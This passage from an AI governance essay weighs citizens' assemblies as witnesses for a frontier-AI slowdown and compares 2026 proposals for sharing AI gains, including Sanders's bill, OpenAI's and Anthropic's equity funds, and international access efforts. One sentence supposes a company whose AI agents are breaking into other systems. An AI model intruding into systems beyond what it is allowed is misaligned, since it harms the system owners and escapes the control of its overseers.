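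Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, suggest that a global assembly could also help with a slowdown. They see the race as an assurance game and think each side needs a witness it trusts to confirm that the others are holding back. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be more credible than evaluators invited by the companies. But its members could not tell from computer records whether a developer had cheated, so they would have to trust the same evaluators.

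Consulting more people also slows decisions. Ireland's citizens' assembly spent five weekends over five months on abortion before recommending in 2017 that the country relax its ban, and voters removed the ban in a referendum the next year. A company whose agents are breaking into other systems cannot wait that long. Responsibility can also become unclear. If a developer, a regulator and an assembly all approve a model that later causes a disaster, each can blame the others, and a company could cite a consultation to defend a decision it had already made.

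A clearer division of work would reduce both problems. The public could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable for which benefits, and what officials may do in an emergency. Officials and companies would then act within those limits and answer for the results, and another assembly could later review their conduct. Somebody would still have to be required to follow the public's advice. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals in 2020, but the government dropped or weakened many of them. On average, the members rated the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

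### Sharing the gains

People who agree on what AI should do may still disagree about who should get the money. The main proposals of 2026 range from model access to public ownership of the companies.

| Proposal | What the developers would give | Who would gain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill, June | 50% of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million | Americans, through yearly payments | Not law |
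| Altman's forum, July | Access to models | Countries that follow the forum's rules | Proposal |
| Altman's fund, July | 5% of OpenAI | Americans, through a public fund | Proposal |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, October | 5% of Anthropic, possibly more later | Undecided | Needs stockholders' approval |

Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the bill as a way to give the public control over AI as well as a share of its profits. The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, a seven-member commission to represent the public's interest in the companies, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders expects the companies to pay a 5% annual dividend, enough for about $1,000 per American. That is optimistic, because large American companies pay closer to 1.2% on average, which would yield about $240 each.

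Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership but not a 50% stake (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, 2026). Trump also showed interest in a "partnership" with the public. Altman later proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to a national fund (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake*, 2026).

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. At a valuation of $1 trillion, those shares would be worth $50 billion, or about $6 for each person in the world. *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the board could add 2% of the shares for each 50% rise in the company's value above a base level. With earlier pledges, about 20% of the shares would go to public benefit. But Anthropic has not said who would oversee the fund or whom it would support. "It's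 all so abstract," said Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, quoted in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026).

Public ownership could also make AI harder to regulate. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that a government with a large stake would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. It might also hesitate to delay a dangerous model if the delay reduced everyone's yearly payment. But a government that owned half of every large developer might be able to slow them all down at once.

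Sanders's bill and Altman's fund would pay only Americans, so they would do little to reconcile China or India to losing the race. The Information's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* points out that even within the United States, some state pension funds will profit from Anthropic's planned share sale long before any national fund exists.

International forums have done more about access to AI than about ownership of it. The 2025 Paris summit launched Current AI, a partnership that began with $400 million for public-interest AI projects, including open data and software. At the Delhi summit a year later, Guterres asked for $3 billion, about a sixteenth of what Anthropic's proposed stake might be worth, to help developing countries build basic AI capacity.

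Promises of access can fail when supplies are short. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the international programme COVAX aimed to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, with priority for people at high risk in every country. It delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022, partly because rich countries had bought much of the early supply. Poorer countries could face the same problem with AI if computing power is scarce and developers serve their best-paying customers first.
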